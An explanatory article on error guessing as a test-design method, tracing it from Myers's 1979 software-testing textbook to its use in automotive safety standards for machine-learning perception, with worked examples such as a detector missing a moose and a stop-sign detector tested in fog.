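# Error guessing in AI safety testing: anticipating the conditions under which a model will fail

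## What error guessing is and what it looks for in an AI system

Error guessing is a way of choosing tests in which people who know how similar systems have failed list the failures they expect, then write a test for each one. Software testers use it on ordinary programs, where a typical guess is that the program will crash when it has to divide by zero. Engineers also use it on systems that contain machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For these systems, the guess is usually about conditions outside the computer, such as fog, a low sun or an animal absent from the training pictures, which can cause a failure even when nothing in the system is broken.

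### Test cases, oracles and guesses

A test case is a scenario with a specific value for each of its aspects, plus pass-fail criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it this way in its safety standard for automated driving, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). The test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right or wrong, such as a formula, an older program that people trust, or a person looking at a screen. The oracle is trivial for software that adds two numbers, but for a self-driving car somebody has to decide how much braking is enough.

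Error guessing is about picking the situation. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2024), the basis of an international exam for software testers, names the knowledge a guesser draws on: how the application has worked in the past, what mistakes its developers tend to make, and how similar applications have failed. The more organised form goes by the name of fault attack. The tester writes or acquires a list of possible errors, defects and failures and designs tests to bring them out. (The three words are not synonyms. A person makes an error, the error leaves a defect in the product, and the defect may or may not cause a failure when the product runs.)

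Other methods pick situations differently. Requirements-based tests check each behaviour described in a document that says what the system should do. Boundary-value tests use inputs at or near the edges of a range, because developers make more mistakes there. For example, if a programmer types "x = 10" where the rule was "x ≤ 10", the inputs 10 and 11 both give the right result, but a value such as 9 exposes the mistake. Random tests draw inputs by chance, regardless of where failures are likely.

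ISTQB treats error guessing as a complement to the systematic methods. It can catch defects they miss, but its success depends heavily on the tester's skill. Its coverage also can't be reported as a percentage, as boundary coverage can, because there is no known total to measure the guesses against.

### From triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with the danger a car can pose even when every part works exactly as its makers built it. A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in the car's electronics, such as a corroded connector or a plus that a programmer wrote instead of a minus. ISO 21448 is named after the property it is supposed to secure, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance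 that can lead to hazardous behaviour.

A gap in the specification is called an insufficiency of specification. ISO gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put the sign in the specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. The same component can have either problem, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates with the software that detects objects in a car's path. The specification is insufficient if engineers asked for a detection range too short for the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they intend it for. If the detector misses too many obstacles, it has a performance insufficiency.

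The distinction between functional insufficiencies and ordinary faults is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults but treats them separately because the remedies differ. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the intended functionality is safe and look for departures from it, so their checks will pass a car that follows an unsafe specification.

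An insufficiency can remain in a car for years without effect until a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario, activates it (the 2019 edition used the term "triggering event"). The component then produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. That output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other components, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what else is on the road and whether a person can regain control in time.

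ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead while driving on a highway, and brakes. The insufficiency is the classifier's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance causes it to misread the sign. The wrong output is the detection of a vehicle that does not exist, and the hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason, which is most dangerous when another car is close behind.

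A condition is only a potential triggering condition until a test or an analysis shows that it has this effect, and every entry on an error guesser's list starts as one. Each entry also needs an operational situation. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), the triggering condition and the operational situation together make the test scenario. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined sensor noise as a triggering condition for a driving model that turns camera images and text into actions. A single noise limit for all driving proved stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios, so "noise" was a sensible guess, but it also had to specify the driving scenario to show where noise was dangerous.

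### A worked example: the missing animal

*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed in ISO/PAS* (2025), a post by the safety-certification company UL Solutions, gives an example of how a gap in training data can lead to a collision. The specification for an object detector's training data leaves out one kind of animal. The detector later misses that animal on a real road or mistakes it for something else, and the car may hit it. The post doesn't name the species, but it could be a moose.

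| Link in the chain | In the example | What the tester has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The data specification omits moose, so the detector has no examples to learn from | That the list of animals has a hole in it, and where |
| Triggering condition | A moose stands in the lane | That moose turn up where this car will drive, and in what light and posture the detector will miss them |
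| Wrong output | The detector reports an empty lane | That it reports nothing at all, since "unknown large object" would have been good enough |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps its speed | That no other component, such as a radar, makes up for the miss |

A moose in the road is an edge case, a rare or unusual situation within the conditions a system may meet; some writers say "corner case". A tester who thinks of the moose must still guess which conditions could cause the system to miss it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima narrow the possibilities by requiring that a triggering condition affect the system's input. Road friction does not alter a camera image, so a slippery road cannot cause the camera's detector to miss the moose, though it can turn a near miss into a crash. The animal's colour does alter the image and may affect detection, so it belongs on the list of things to vary.

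Then the tester fills in values. A full-size dummy stands side-on in the lane at dusk, the road is dry, and the car approaches at 80 km/h. To pass, the car must stop before it reaches the dummy.

To illustrate what this criterion requires of the detector, suppose the moose dummy comes within detection range at 60 metres and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, the stopping distance is v²/2a, about 41 metres. That leaves 19 metres to spare, which the car covers in 0.85 seconds. If the camera delivers ten frames a second and the brakes respond at once, the car will still stop in time if the detector misses the dummy in eight consecutive frames, but not if it misses it in nine.

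Czarnecki and Kuwajima's refinement of the ISO model describes the dangerous error as a pattern over time, such as the total duration of missed detection during an approach. One missed frame is usually harmless because the car can brake a little harder afterwards. A persistent miss leaves no room to recover, so a detector's score on single photographs is not enough to determine whether the car passes.

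Someone still has to decide which behaviour is acceptable and which is hazardous. ISO 21448 uses the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it, as *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on finding triggering conditions, points out. In practice, developers set an acceptance criterion for each hazard. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) recommends agreed tolerances where no exact right answer exists, such as a maximum stopping distance. Average error can be a misleading measure of risk. In *When and How Severely*, two kinds of disturbance with the same mean error in the car's path can carry different risks, because the failures from one may cluster among the severe cases.

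If the car hits the dummy, the tester has confirmed that a moose at dusk is a triggering condition. If the car stops, the tester has learned how it responds to this dummy in this light, but less about how it would respond to a real moose walking out of the trees.

### The four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 also offers a way to classify such a discovery. It sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the system would behave dangerously in them.

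| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Until somebody thinks of the moose, it is an unknown hazardous scenario (area 3), in which the car would behave dangerously. Error guessing aims to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2. This does not make the car safer by itself. The developers still have to retrain the detector, add a sensor or restrict where the car may drive, and if the repair works, the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1. If a guessed scenario turns out to be harmless, it moves from area 4 to area 1, which is useful to know but does not shrink area 3.

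The two hazardous areas call for different evidence. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. A list of guesses helps directly with the first task. For the second, it can only turn some unknown scenarios into known ones, without showing how many remain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that although the standard allows for repeated rounds of experiment, it depends on developers being able to make their specifications complete enough before the cars go into use.

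Results from both areas go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The sensor-noise experiment is a small example. The claim is that the planner stays within its permitted conditions when the sensors are noisy, and the evidence includes a separate noise limit for each scenario.

### Misuse is in scope, attacks are not

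A driver can be part of a triggering condition. ISO includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in SOTIF and distinguishes two forms. In direct misuse, the driver's action can itself set off the hazardous behaviour. For example, someone switches on a highway function in town, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. That is a potential triggering condition, and a tester guessing errors should list it. In indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while a hands-free system that needs supervision is steering, the driver does not cause the steering error but is unable to correct it. The tester then also has to guess the conditions under which the driver-monitoring camera will fail to detect closed eyes.

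SOTIF excludes cyberattacks, which a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. The draft text in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives the example of a substitute hand that fools the sensor checking for hands on the wheel. The standard therefore covers a driver who dozes off, but not one who uses a fake hand in order to doze.

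### Why a learned model is harder to guess about

Much of a software tester's skill is knowing the mistakes programmers make. Boundary-value testing works because people mistype comparisons, and a tester who suspects this mistake can check the code. A learned model has no equivalent line of code to check. In ISTQB's example, an image classifier for cats contains patterns extracted from pictures of cats rather than an explicit rule about them. Researchers have proposed substitutes for reading the code, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold at some point during testing. Neuron coverage can identify parts of the network that the tests never exercised, but not whether the exercised parts work for the right reasons.

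The specification also gives testers less to work from. Requirements for many AI systems begin as vague goals, and the training data implicitly supply the rest. The car that could not detect moose may never have had a written requirement to detect them. If so, testers could not have derived the test from the requirements, and the omission would go unnoticed until someone guessed it.

An AI system can also fail in ways that are unfamiliar to testers. A network can learn spurious correlations, and ISTQB warns that even rigorously tested models can behave unexpectedly after slight variations in input. For example, a detector whose training pictures showed cows only on grass might miss a cow on asphalt. Testers easily think of fog and glare because these trouble human drivers too, but few would think of the cow test from their own driving experience, since drivers don't have that problem.

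This sensitivity also makes it less reliable to test one value as a stand-in for a whole class of inputs, a shortcut that saves testers of ordinary software a great deal of work. A model's result on one moose at one distance is poor evidence of how it will do on another moose or at another distance. Testers of learned models therefore measure error rates on a slice, a group of inputs that share a describable feature, such as large animals at dusk. The overall score can hide failures on a slice. If one picture in a thousand shows a moose, a classifier that gets every moose wrong and everything else right still scores 99.9 per cent.

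## Testers' lists of likely mistakes in ordinary software, from 1979

Glenford Myers, an American computer scientist, first described error guessing in print in 1979, in the textbook *The Art of Software Testing*. The third edition (2011) uses it to explain why some people seem to have "a knack for sniffing out errors" without following any particular method. Myers thought these people were using a method, mostly without noticing it. They look at a program and guess, from intuition and experience, what kinds of mistake it probably contains.

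Myers gives no procedure for error guessing because he doesn't think there is one. He instead describes a list of possible errors and the situations that tend to produce them. A value of zero is one such situation, so the tester tries inputs of zero and inputs that force the program to output zero. Where the number of items can vary, the tester tries none and one. Myers also tells testers to consider what the programmer may have assumed while reading the specification, since its writer may have left something out by accident or thought it too obvious to mention.

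### Four guesses about a sorting routine

Myers illustrates error guessing with examples, the first of which is a sorting routine. He suggests testing it with an empty list, a list with one entry, a list whose entries are all equal and a list that is already sorted. The designer may have overlooked these special cases.

Suppose a programmer writes the sort so that it takes the first entry, then puts every smaller entry in one pile and every larger entry in another. It sorts each non-empty pile in the same way, then joins the smaller entries, the first entry and the larger entries in that order. This routine correctly sorts 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7 and other ordinary shuffled lists of different numbers.

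| Guess | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Crash | There is no first entry to take |
| One entry: 5 | Correct | Both piles are empty, and the routine skips them |
| All equal: 5, 5, 5 | A single 5 | The other two are neither smaller nor larger than the first, so they go into neither pile |
| Already sorted: 1 to 10,000 | Correct but slow | The smaller pile is always empty, so each round disposes of only one entry |

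Testing the second guess reveals no failure, as often happens. Whether the fourth reveals one depends on the test oracle. The routine makes about 50 million comparisons on the sorted list, against an average of roughly 156,000 when the same numbers are shuffled. The output is right both times, so the extra comparisons count as a failure only if somebody has set a time limit.

The lost duplicates best show why guessing is useful. Seven whole numbers drawn at random between 1 and a million will include a repeat only about once in 48,000 tries, but a tester who has seen a program lose records because two customers had the same name will try duplicates right away. Myers's guesses for another program, which marks exams, include two students with the same name or number.

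Some guesses require knowing how the program probably works inside. Myers suggests testing a binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted table by repeatedly halving it, on tables of 15, 16 and 17 entries. Searching 15 entries takes at most four steps, while searching 16 can take five, so testing both sizes can reveal that the programmer miscounted the steps.

Myers proposed using error guessing alongside other methods. His longest example is DISPLAY, a command that prints part of a computer's memory. He first applies cause-effect graphing, a method that turns the specification into a network of logical conditions and derives tests from their combinations. This gives 37 usable test cases. Boundary-value analysis adds 23 conditions, and the tester can fit them all into the same 37 cases by changing the values. Error guessing then adds four commands: two in which the second value is incomplete,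 one with an extra item at the end, and one with leading zeros.

In Myers's overall strategy, error guessing is the fourth of five steps. It comes after the tests of combinations, boundaries and classes of input, and before a check of how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised. Myers warns that following all five steps does not guarantee finding every error.

### From a knack to a catalogue

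Programmers build new programs from familiar parts, such as lists, searches and temporary files, and make the same mistakes with them. A tester can therefore start with somebody else's list of likely mistakes.

Myers had such a list for people who read code instead of running it. *An Error Checklist for Inspections*, on O'Reilly's site, comes from the second edition of his book. Its first question is whether the program uses a variable before giving it a value, which Myers thought was probably the most common programming error. He invites readers to add mistakes specific to their programming language and any they discover after they start using the list.

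Later catalogues addressed testers more directly. Cem Kaner, Jack Falk and Hung Quoc Nguyen listed common software errors in an appendix to their textbook *Testing Computer Software*. In 2003 Kaner and Giri Vijayaraghavan argued that testers should use such a catalogue as a source of test ideas, by picking a way of failing from the list and working out what input would cause it. James Whittaker's *How to Break Software*, from the same year, consists of numbered attacks. The first is to supply inputs that force every error message to appear.

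Sorting the entries into a defect taxonomy, a classification of faults by type, helps a tester notice which types the tests don't cover. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) describes the faults in an experiment using six classes. The table gives an example of each class and a test that a guesser might write for it.

| Class | Example of a fault | A test to expose it |
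|---|---|---|
| Initialization | A variable has the wrong value when a module starts | Run the same task twice and compare the results |
| Computation | The programmer typed the wrong arithmetic operator | Avoid 2 and 2, which give 4 whether the program adds or multiplies |
| Control | The condition in an "if" statement is wrong | Try values on both sides of the condition |
| Interface | A module assumes that another has filled a table with blanks | Pass it a table full of old data |
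| Data | The program miscounts the position of the last item | Search for the last item |
| Cosmetic | An error message contains a spelling mistake | Trigger the message and read it |

Basili and Selby also separated faults of commission, where the code is wrong, from faults of omission, where the programmer forgot to include something. They admit that classifying faults is inexact and that another analyst could have sorted theirs differently. That hardly matters to a tester looking for ideas, but it matters more to anyone counting how many types of fault the tests have covered.

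### The standard, and the missing denominator

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 (2015), an international standard for test techniques, defines the formal version of error guessing. The tester is to draw up a list of likely mistakes from an understanding of the program or similar ones, or from the knowledge of other stakeholders. The tester then picks an entry, writes a test for it with an expected result, and repeats this until "the required testing has been completed".

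The standard's worked example is a program that adds an exam mark out of 75 to a coursework mark out of 25 and returns a grade from A to D. It should return a fault message if either mark is out of range. The example has six guesses, including a null value, a zero, a negative number and the two marks in reverse order. Five can occur in the first field, the second field or both, which makes fifteen tests. The reversed marks need only one test, for a total of sixteen.

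The sixteenth test enters 20 for the exam and 55 for the coursework. The sum is 75, enough for an A, so a program that checks only the total will award the top grade despite an impossible mark.

For most techniques, the standard defines coverage as N/T × 100 per cent, where T is the number of things to cover and N is the number the tests exercised. Its example of equivalence partitioning, which divides inputs and outputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, uses the same grading program. The tests exercise all 22 classes, so coverage is 100 per cent. For error guessing, the standard recognises no coverage items and gives no way to calculate coverage. A tester could report having tried six guesses out of six, but that total would come from the tester's own list.

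Like error guessing, random testing has no recognised coverage items in the standard. Inclusion therefore never meant that a technique had been shown to be effective. BSI, the British standards body, says the document describes techniques that are widely accepted in the industry. The 2021 edition still includes error guessing.

### Experiments on testers

The main experiments on testers' experience studied how much experience matters, or whether testers need to design their tests in advance. None tested error guessing by itself, so the results apply to it only by inference.

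Basili and Selby worked with 74 people between 1982 and 1984: 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation. Each person tested three of the study's four programs, using a different technique on each. The techniques were reading the code, functional testing (choosing inputs from the specification by classes and boundaries) and structural testing (choosing inputs until every statement in the code had run). The four programs contained 34 faults. The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading code than by using the other two techniques.

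Expertise helped, but less than one would expect if error guessing were a knack. The most expert professionals, who averaged 15 years of experience, found more faults than their intermediate and junior colleagues, but the intermediate group did no better than the juniors. Years of experience correlated only 0.22 with the number of faults found, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in results, and 0.41 with faults found per hour. Individuals differed widely, so a manager who picked a tester by length of service could easily have picked a poor one.

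A good input was also not enough, because people who ran the programs noticed only 70 per cent of the faults visible in the output. An error guesser who feeds 500 names to the faulty sorting routine and skims the result may likewise see that the list is in order but miss that it now has only 498 names.

The professionals also estimated what percentage of the faults they had found. The code readers' estimates correlated well with the actual percentages (0.79), but the functional testers' estimates had no significant correlation with them. Functional testing is the closest of the three techniques to error guessing, because the tester picks inputs and observes the outputs. If the result carries over to error guessing, a tester's sense of having found most of the faults is poor evidence that they have.

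Written lists have some experimental support. *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2012) describes an experiment in which Poon and colleagues asked people to identify the categories of input that a program's tests should cover. Experienced testers found more categories and made fewer mistakes overall, although they made more mistakes of certain kinds, and their advantage shrank as the program became more complicated. Checklists reduced the number of missed categories and every type of mistake. This experiment is closer to error guessing than Basili and Selby's, but the researchers did not count failures in a running program.

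### Planned tests against improvised ones

Most of the later evidence concerns exploratory testing, in which a person designs and runs tests at the same time and uses each result to decide what to try next. *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* (Itkonen, 2011) reports that textbooks had acknowledged this approach since the 1970s, but mostly as error guessing or ad hoc testing and without explaining how to do it.

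Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007) compared exploratory testing with testing from cases that the tester had written beforehand. Seventy-nine advanced software engineering students each spent two 90-minute sessions, one for each approach, testing an open-source application that contained both real and planted defects. The researchers found no significant difference in the number, type, severity or difficulty of the defects detected. The sessions with prepared cases produced significantly more false reports.

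*Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) replicated the experiment with 51 students and the text editor jEdit. It again found no difference in the number of defects detected, and exploratory testing was more efficient because it took less design work. Itkonen's dissertation cites two earlier comparisons by other researchers, one on mobile phone software, in which the less scripted approach was also as effective and took less effort.

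Students in these experiments could have guessed errors with or without prepared test cases, so the results are not victories for error guessing. A student who thought of trying an empty file was guessing errors, whether the idea came while preparing test cases or halfway through an exploratory session. DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a practitioner's critique of the 2007 experiment, says the experiment has serious problems and objects to the common treatment of exploratory testing as a technique. Itkonen and his co-authors call it an approach in their 2012 paper, because an exploratory tester can use boundary values or any other technique along the way. The experiments do show that writing the cases down first brought no detectable gain for students with an hour and a half.

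For the 2012 paper, researchers filmed professional testers in 12 sessions at four companies and asked them to think aloud. They sorted the knowledge the testers used into three kinds: knowledge of the domain (what the customer uses the software for), of the system, and of software engineering in general. The testers used this knowledge both to choose what to test and as an oracle, to recognise a wrong result when no document gave the right one. For example, an accountant can recognise an impossible balance without knowing the correct one.

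Many of the failures were what Itkonen and colleagues call windfalls, which appeared outside the part of the program that the tester was focusing on. Testers could find these failures without predicting them, which is a difficulty for a method that starts with a list of likely mistakes. But they had to be watching, with enough knowledge to recognise the failures. A script that compares one output with one expected value would have missed them. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how many failures less knowledgeable testers would have found.

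### Objections to guessing, and the usual answer

Critics say that the results of error guessing depend on who does it, that nobody can repeat the work and that it has no natural end. The experiments support the first complaint, because individuals differed so much. TMAP's *Error Guessing (EG)*, an entry in a handbook of test methods, makes the second, saying that testers mostly leave their tests and results undocumented. It therefore recommends exploratory testing instead.

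Writing down the tests makes error guessing partly repeatable. Once the sorting test "5, 5, 5" and its expected result are written down, anyone can run it again after the next change to the program. The guessing itself can't be repeated, because another tester would have written a different list. Using several guessers with different backgrounds can help, and they need not be testers. TMAP notes that a user or an administrator may know the exceptional situations from practice.

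The third complaint is harder to answer. Some exploratory testers work in sessions of a few hours, with a stated mission and a debriefing afterwards. This provides a record and a time to stop, but the time limit doesn't show what faults remain. Myers's fifth step, the check on the program's logic, gives testing as a whole a measurable target. But it doesn't show whether the guesses were sufficient either, and it is weakest at detecting missing code. In Basili and Selby's experiment, 44 per cent of the structural testers found no faults of omission.

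The usual answer to critics who fault error guessing for having no coverage measure is the one ISTQB gives, that it supplements the systematic methods and isn't meant to do their job. Beer and Ramler reached a similar view from three industrial case studies, which Itkonen reviews. They found that testers designed their cases largely from experience, and that this was an important addition to tests based on requirements. The answer is fair as long as the team also uses the other methods, but a team with no usable specification has little for its guesses to supplement.

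### What testers believed when machine learning arrived

By the mid-2010s, when carmakers were turning to learned image recognition, few people in software testing considered experience a poor substitute for method. Industry studies had found that thorough, documented test cases did not dominate everyday practice. Itkonen and colleagues wrote in 2012 that automation was unlikely to replace manual testing in the foreseeable future. Testers surveyed by Merkel and Kanij rated experience in testing and in the application domain as important to performance, and specific training or certification as unimportant.

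The experiments had given testers some reason for this confidence, but had not measured what share of a program's faults a list of guesses would catch. Testers trusted the lists because programmers kept making the same mistakes, such as forgetting that an input list could be empty. When car safety standards borrowed error guessing, engineers had to apply it to systems that had learned much of their behaviour from data, and nobody yet had decades of experience of how those systems failed.

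## Car safety standards take up the method, 2011 to 2025

Error guessing entered car safety through ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, first published in 2011. Part 6, which covers software, requires engineers to derive the tests for each unit of software using four methods: analysis of the requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. The committee had in mind ordinary code, which a programmer writes from a specification and a colleague can read. Within a few years carmakers were using learned models to recognise pedestrians, and it was unclear how much of Part 6 still applied.

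### Which software methods survive machine learning

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, checked every requirement in Part 6 against machine learning. They found two main obstacles: engineers cannot write a complete specification for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, and reviewers cannot read a trained neural network as they would read code.

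Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of each obstacle by calculating a weighted share of the recommended methods that still work. ISO 26262 grades its methods separately for four levels of risk. At each level, they gave a highly recommended method two points and a recommended one a single point, then divided the points of the methods that still work by the points of all the methods. If a level had two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and the only one that still worked was highly recommended, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. The table gives the average scores over the four levels.

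| Situation | Verification (reviewing and analysing the design) | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can read the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but nobody can read the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

An unreadable model costs testers almost nothing, while a missing specification costs them about half their methods.

Salay and Czarnecki judged all four ways of deriving tests, including error guessing, "directly applicable to ML given a partial specification". A partial specification is a rule that constrains the answers without settling all of them. In one of their examples, anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. Someone who is in a wheelchair, has a missing arm or has a hidden head is also a pedestrian but falls outside the rule. An error guesser could turn these exceptions into tests.

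Another kind of partial specification is an invariant, which states that a certain change to the input should not change the output. It can be written as F(g(I)) = F(I), where I is a picture, F is the classifier and g is the change, such as adding snow. A tester who suspects that snow will hide pedestrians can add it to pictures in which the classifier correctly found one. The invariant then serves as the test oracle, and any changed answer is a failure.

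The claim that all four methods depend on the specification fits error guessing least well. Myers told testers to look for what the specification had left out. A tester can think of the wheelchair user without a written rule, and can see whether the detector found her, because people are good at recognising pedestrians. So error guessing probably loses less than the other three methods when the specification is missing.

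Salay and Czarnecki also proposed using the four methods earlier in development. In Part 6, the methods produce tests for a piece of software. In the adapted version, they produce requirements for the whole data set, which supplies both the training and the test pictures. If someone thinks of wheelchairs, the detector can be trained on pictures of wheelchair users. But if nobody thinks of moose, they will be missing from both the training and the test pictures, and the detector will still pass.

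Failed tests also need different treatment when the software is a learned model. Programmers can remove every error that ordinary software makes on a known input, so Part 6 treats each failure as serious. A learned model normally gets part of its test set wrong, so engineers have to decide what error rate the safety requirements allow. Salay and Czarnecki also recommend checking why a test passed, since a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

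### Manhole covers and drinks cans

In January 2019 ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, which applied error guessing to the whole car. It was a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It mainly covered emergency braking and driver assistance that a person supervises. ISO has since withdrawn it.

The document lists fourteen methods for deriving tests and analyses, the fifth of which is "Error guessing based on knowledge or experience". Several of the others also draw on experience, including the analysis of lessons learned, environmental conditions and the known limits of sensors. A tester who remembers that a low sun blinded last year's camera could file the resulting test under any of these headings, so it is hard to tell what error guessing contributes by itself. The list is only guidance, since engineers "can" use an appropriate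 combination of the methods, whereas Part 6 of ISO 26262 says they "shall" derive tests from the four methods it lists.

Error guessing appears again in two of twelve methods for evaluating residual risk, the risk that remains from situations nobody has identified. Both use test cases derived from "a technical analysis and by error guessing". One runs randomised cases with the system, or a model of it, connected to a simulated environment. The other runs selected cases in a real vehicle.

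An annex gives the example of an emergency brake that relies on radar. The engineers suspect that the system may mistake the echo from a manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can for an obstacle. Needless braking could cause the car behind to hit this one, and the driver can do nothing about it. So the engineers limit how hard or how long the system may brake. They then test the known conditions on a track, in simulation or on a long drive, and resolve all of them except a moving drinks can, which the system still reacts to. They accept this because they assume that a can very rarely moves in front of a car.

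ISO does not call the first list error guessing, although someone had to anticipate the can. ISO names the method only later, as a source of vehicle tests for unknown scenarios, alongside a long drive meant to provide statistical evidence about whatever remains. It gives no figure for how often cans blow across roads, so the decision to accept the failure also depends on a guess about frequency.

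Clause 7 of the document gives engineers more guidance on where to look. They can start from a component's known limits and ask which scenarios would expose them, or start from the surroundings and foreseeable misuse and ask which limits these would expose. The clause lists categories such as weather, glare, road infrastructure, interference from other vehicles and the behaviour of other drivers. Some examples are not obvious, such as a heavy woollen coat, which can affect an ultrasonic sensor. For each category, the engineers draw up a detailed list from knowledge and experience.

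The 2019 text also sets a coverage target for engineers who work from a list of known triggering events. Their tests should cover every event on the list, which is easier when the list is short, and reviewers check before release that they did.

### What the 2022 edition changed

ISO replaced the specification with a full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022. The standard is 181 pages long, up from 54, and now covers every level of driving automation, including cars that need no driver. Clause 7, which had covered "triggering events", grew from under three pages to about seven and is now titled "Identification and evaluation of potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions".

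The longer title gives equal weight to the weakness in the system and the condition that exposes it. An entry that just says "fog" is incomplete until someone adds how fog is expected to affect the system, such as by reducing the range at which the camera can detect a parked lorry. The word "potential" also lets a team formally record a suspicion without having to defend it as a finding.

Another heading changed from the acceptability of the triggering events to the acceptability of "the system's response" to them. This is more sensible, because carmakers have no control over events such as fog.

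The standard covers misuse in its own subclause, and an example elsewhere in it shows why misuse complicates guessing. A car steers itself on the highway while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Someone gets hurt only if one condition makes the car follow a wrong path while another stops the camera from noticing that the driver isn't paying attention. A tester who considers the conditions one at a time may dismiss both, since an alert driver would correct the steering and a blinded camera does no harm while the steering works. But driving into a low sun might cause both problems at once, if glare hides the lane markings from one camera and sunglasses hide the driver's eyes from the other.

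The 2022 edition also added a clause for the period after customers start using the function. It covers what to observe in the field and how to resolve problems, so the list of conditions can still grow after the car goes on sale.

### The stop sign in the fog

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies error guessing, which carmakers already used on ordinary code, to the parts of a car that contain AI, including neural networks. According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), engineers must derive test cases using best practices, including an appropriate combination of the four methods in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262-6. The fourth method is "error guessing based on knowledge or experience".

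Each test also needs pass-fail criteria, and together the tests must adequately verify the component's safety requirements across the inputs it is meant to handle. In an annex to its August 2024 draft, ISO reviews ISO 26262-6 to identify what needs adapting for machine learning, much as Salay and Czarnecki did six years earlier.

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the use case for the British Standards Institution (BSI), about a camera system that has to find stop signs. The system must detect a sign correctly in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, a requirement derived from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The engineers translate this and two other requirements, on false detections and on position, into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This measure combines missed signs, false detections and how well the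 predicted box fits the sign. The model has to reach 0.90 in all of the following conditions.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 pictures of German road signs in 43 classes. One picture of each class in each combination would take about 74,000 pictures, more than the whole set, although some combinations can't occur. Each combination therefore has very few pictures at best, so it matters which combinations the testers choose to examine more closely.

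In the example, people who did not develop the model create the pictures for the final tests. This guards against the moose problem, because a second group may think of what the first forgot. They add pictures at the extremes of each range, which is boundary-value testing. After talking with domain experts, they also add combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems have found especially hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. When they can't get a real photograph, they alter an existing one. Choosing these hard combinations fits the definition of error guessing, though Hawkins doesn't call it that.

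The engineers expect fog to be particularly hard for this car's sensors, so they add artificial haze to the pictures and increase it until the model fails its requirement. The model they chose keeps a mean average precision of at least 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

The haze level is a setting for altering pictures, and Hawkins doesn't convert it into metres of visibility. The stated aim is to show that the model detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example gives no human score. The 0.5 limit is for haze alone, so it doesn't show how well the model performs under the experts' combination of fog, a hidden sign and low light. The test does replace a vague worry about fog with a measured limit. Hawkins notes that findings like this could lead the carmaker to restrict the system to a certain level of fog.

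Experts will not think of a case like the cow on asphalt by asking what troubles human drivers, but they could by asking what troubled earlier automated systems, if somebody recorded those failures.

### Outside the car industry

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025) covers AI systems in any industry. It applies the general software testing standards to AI, including ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, the catalogue of techniques that defines error guessing. Testers identify risks, rank them by likelihood and consequence, and choose tests to address them. They can draw these risks from checklists, the system's functions or its parts, such as its training data.

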